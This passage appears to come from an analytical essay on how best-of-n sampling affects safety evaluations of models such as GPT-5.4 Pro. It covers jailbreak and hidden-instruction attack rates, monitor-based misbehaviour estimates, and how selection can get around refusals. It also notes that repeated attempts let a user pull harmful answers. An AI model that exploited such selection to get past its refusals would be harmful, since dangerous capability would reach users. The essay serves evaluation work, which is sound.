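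The Next Web (2026) reported in September that a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra would follow for paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some results that are relevant to selection because they count failures over several attempts. One jailbreak test allows n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. In a test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

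With the worst possible scorer, best-of-n fails if any of its n samples fails, just as an attacker with n attempts succeeds if any one of them works. But an attacker who adapts changes the prompt between attempts, so the jailbreak rate over n attempts doesn't measure how often best-of-n fails on one prompt. To measure that, an evaluator has to repeat the same prompt.

The Astra card also reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and found no misbehaviour at the highest severity level. If the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing, this result supports a rate of at most one in 18,000 tasks. For a system that chose among 64 attempts at each task, it would support only a limit of one in 280.

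Readers often can't tell which sampling setup produced a published score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* compared recent reports with a reporting standard and found that none reported detailed test conditions well. OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 plots performance against reasoning effort, which is more informative than a single number. A similar plot against the number of parallel samples would show what selection adds.

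### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests of the Thinking version. Critics objected that OpenAI had published no safety evaluations of Pro, although it was probably the strongest system available for some risky work, including biological research.

Defenders replied that Pro is the same underlying model with software that runs it several times and combines the results. Customers can already build such software themselves, so the defenders argued that if the model is safe to release to them, OpenAI's own version should be safe too. The critics accepted that Pro probably works this way, but still wanted someone to measure the system that people use.

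The strength of the reply depends on how Pro combines its samples. OpenAI describes the setting as "parallel test time compute", which could mean serving one sample unchanged, taking a vote or writing a new answer from several drafts.

If Pro serves one of n samples unchanged, its failure rate is at most n times the ordinary model's. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards. With 64 samples, the limit for Pro would be about 3.6%. Pro's actual rate could be far lower than 0.056% if the software that chooses the sample favors replies that follow the policy. If Pro merges drafts, the ordinary model's failure rate sets no limit on Pro's.

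The point about customers' own software is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who sends a request 64 times and keeps the most harmful reply is already choosing as the worst possible scorer would, so Pro may add little for that person. It could still add something if its software reads hidden reasoning that customers can't see. To cover this kind of misuse, an evaluation has to allow for repeated attempts, which a single draw per prompt does not. The argument is weak for ordinary users, who receive whatever the software picks and may never see the alternatives.

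A fairly small direct test could settle much of the disagreement about failure rates. OpenAI estimated the harassment figure by taking past conversations with identifying details removed, having the new model write a new last reply, and labelling the result automatically. It could do the same with Pro on 10,000 conversations. It would expect about six violations if Pro behaves like the ordinary model, and about 360 if selection among 64 samples has its worst possible effect. OpenAI warns that estimates made this way can be significantly biased, but a difference that large would probably still show.

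### Failure rates and capability

The critics have a stronger case on capability, because selection is meant to raise it. The ordinary model's capability score is therefore a poor proxy for Pro's, even when its failure rate is a good proxy. OpenAI itself says in the GPT-5.4 card that its capability results are a lower bound, and that the model could score higher with other software around it.

On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about six times as large as GPT-5.5's, but well short of the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would need further investigation.

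On questions about hands-on biology that experts answer from experience, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. According to the Astra card, the set has 60 questions, so Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the baseline. That margin is weak evidence that Pro differs from experts, but the results show that the ordinary model and Pro can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

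Evaluators can estimate the possible gain without access to Pro. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. The model solved 66.7% of them on a single attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 90.5%. A system that ran the model five times and always recognised success would reach about 90%. Pass@n, the share of tasks on which at least one of n attempts succeeds, is an upper limit on capability for any rule that serves one of n independent attempts, just as the n-fold bound is an upper limit on failures. It holds for every scorer, but evaluators can learn little from it about how good a particular scorer is.

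Refusals increase the difference between a single draw and a selected one. Astra scored 63% on the same hands-on biology questions, or 90% if every refusal counts as a right answer. If a model refuses a question in 90% of its draws, a scorer that ranks refusals last would return a refusal only when all 64 draws were refusals, which happens 0.12% of the time. A developer who relies on refusals to keep users from accessing a dangerous capability has to test them with selection turned on.

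On dangerous subjects, the same answer can be both a success on a capability test and a safety failure. Evaluators still need to report the two results separately, because a failure rate measures how often harmful answers reach users, while a capability score measures how much those answers could help someone.

### Changes that require a new test

A deployer who keeps every draw, score and label can often update a result without starting again. For a rule that serves one of n independent draws, the table shows what happens to each kind of evidence.

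| Change | Audit of the base model | Direct test of served outputs |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer draws (n) | Recalculate the limit with the new n | Repeat |
| New scorer | Still holds | Rescore saved groups and label the new winners |
| New filter threshold | Still holds if the number of tries has a cap | Repeat, or apply the filter to saved groups |
| New temperature, model version or system prompt | Repeat | Repeat |
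| New mix of user prompts | Repeat if the guarantee is an average over prompts | Repeat |
| Merging drafts into a new answer | No longer applies | Repeat on merged answers |
| New definition of failure | Relabel the draws | Relabel the served outputs |

Rescoring saved groups is a fair test of a new scorer only if nobody used those groups to build it. A reward model trained on their labelled failures may give those outputs low scores but still give high scores to other failures of the same kind.

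If a filter has no cap on tries, a deployer who changes its threshold has to measure the new acceptance rate before quoting a limit from the old audit.

The mix of prompts can change without any decision by the deployer, as new users arrive or existing users find new uses. Regularly labelling a random sample of live outputs can detect this. Labelling 1,000 outputs a day and finding no failures for a month supports an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate for that month's traffic.
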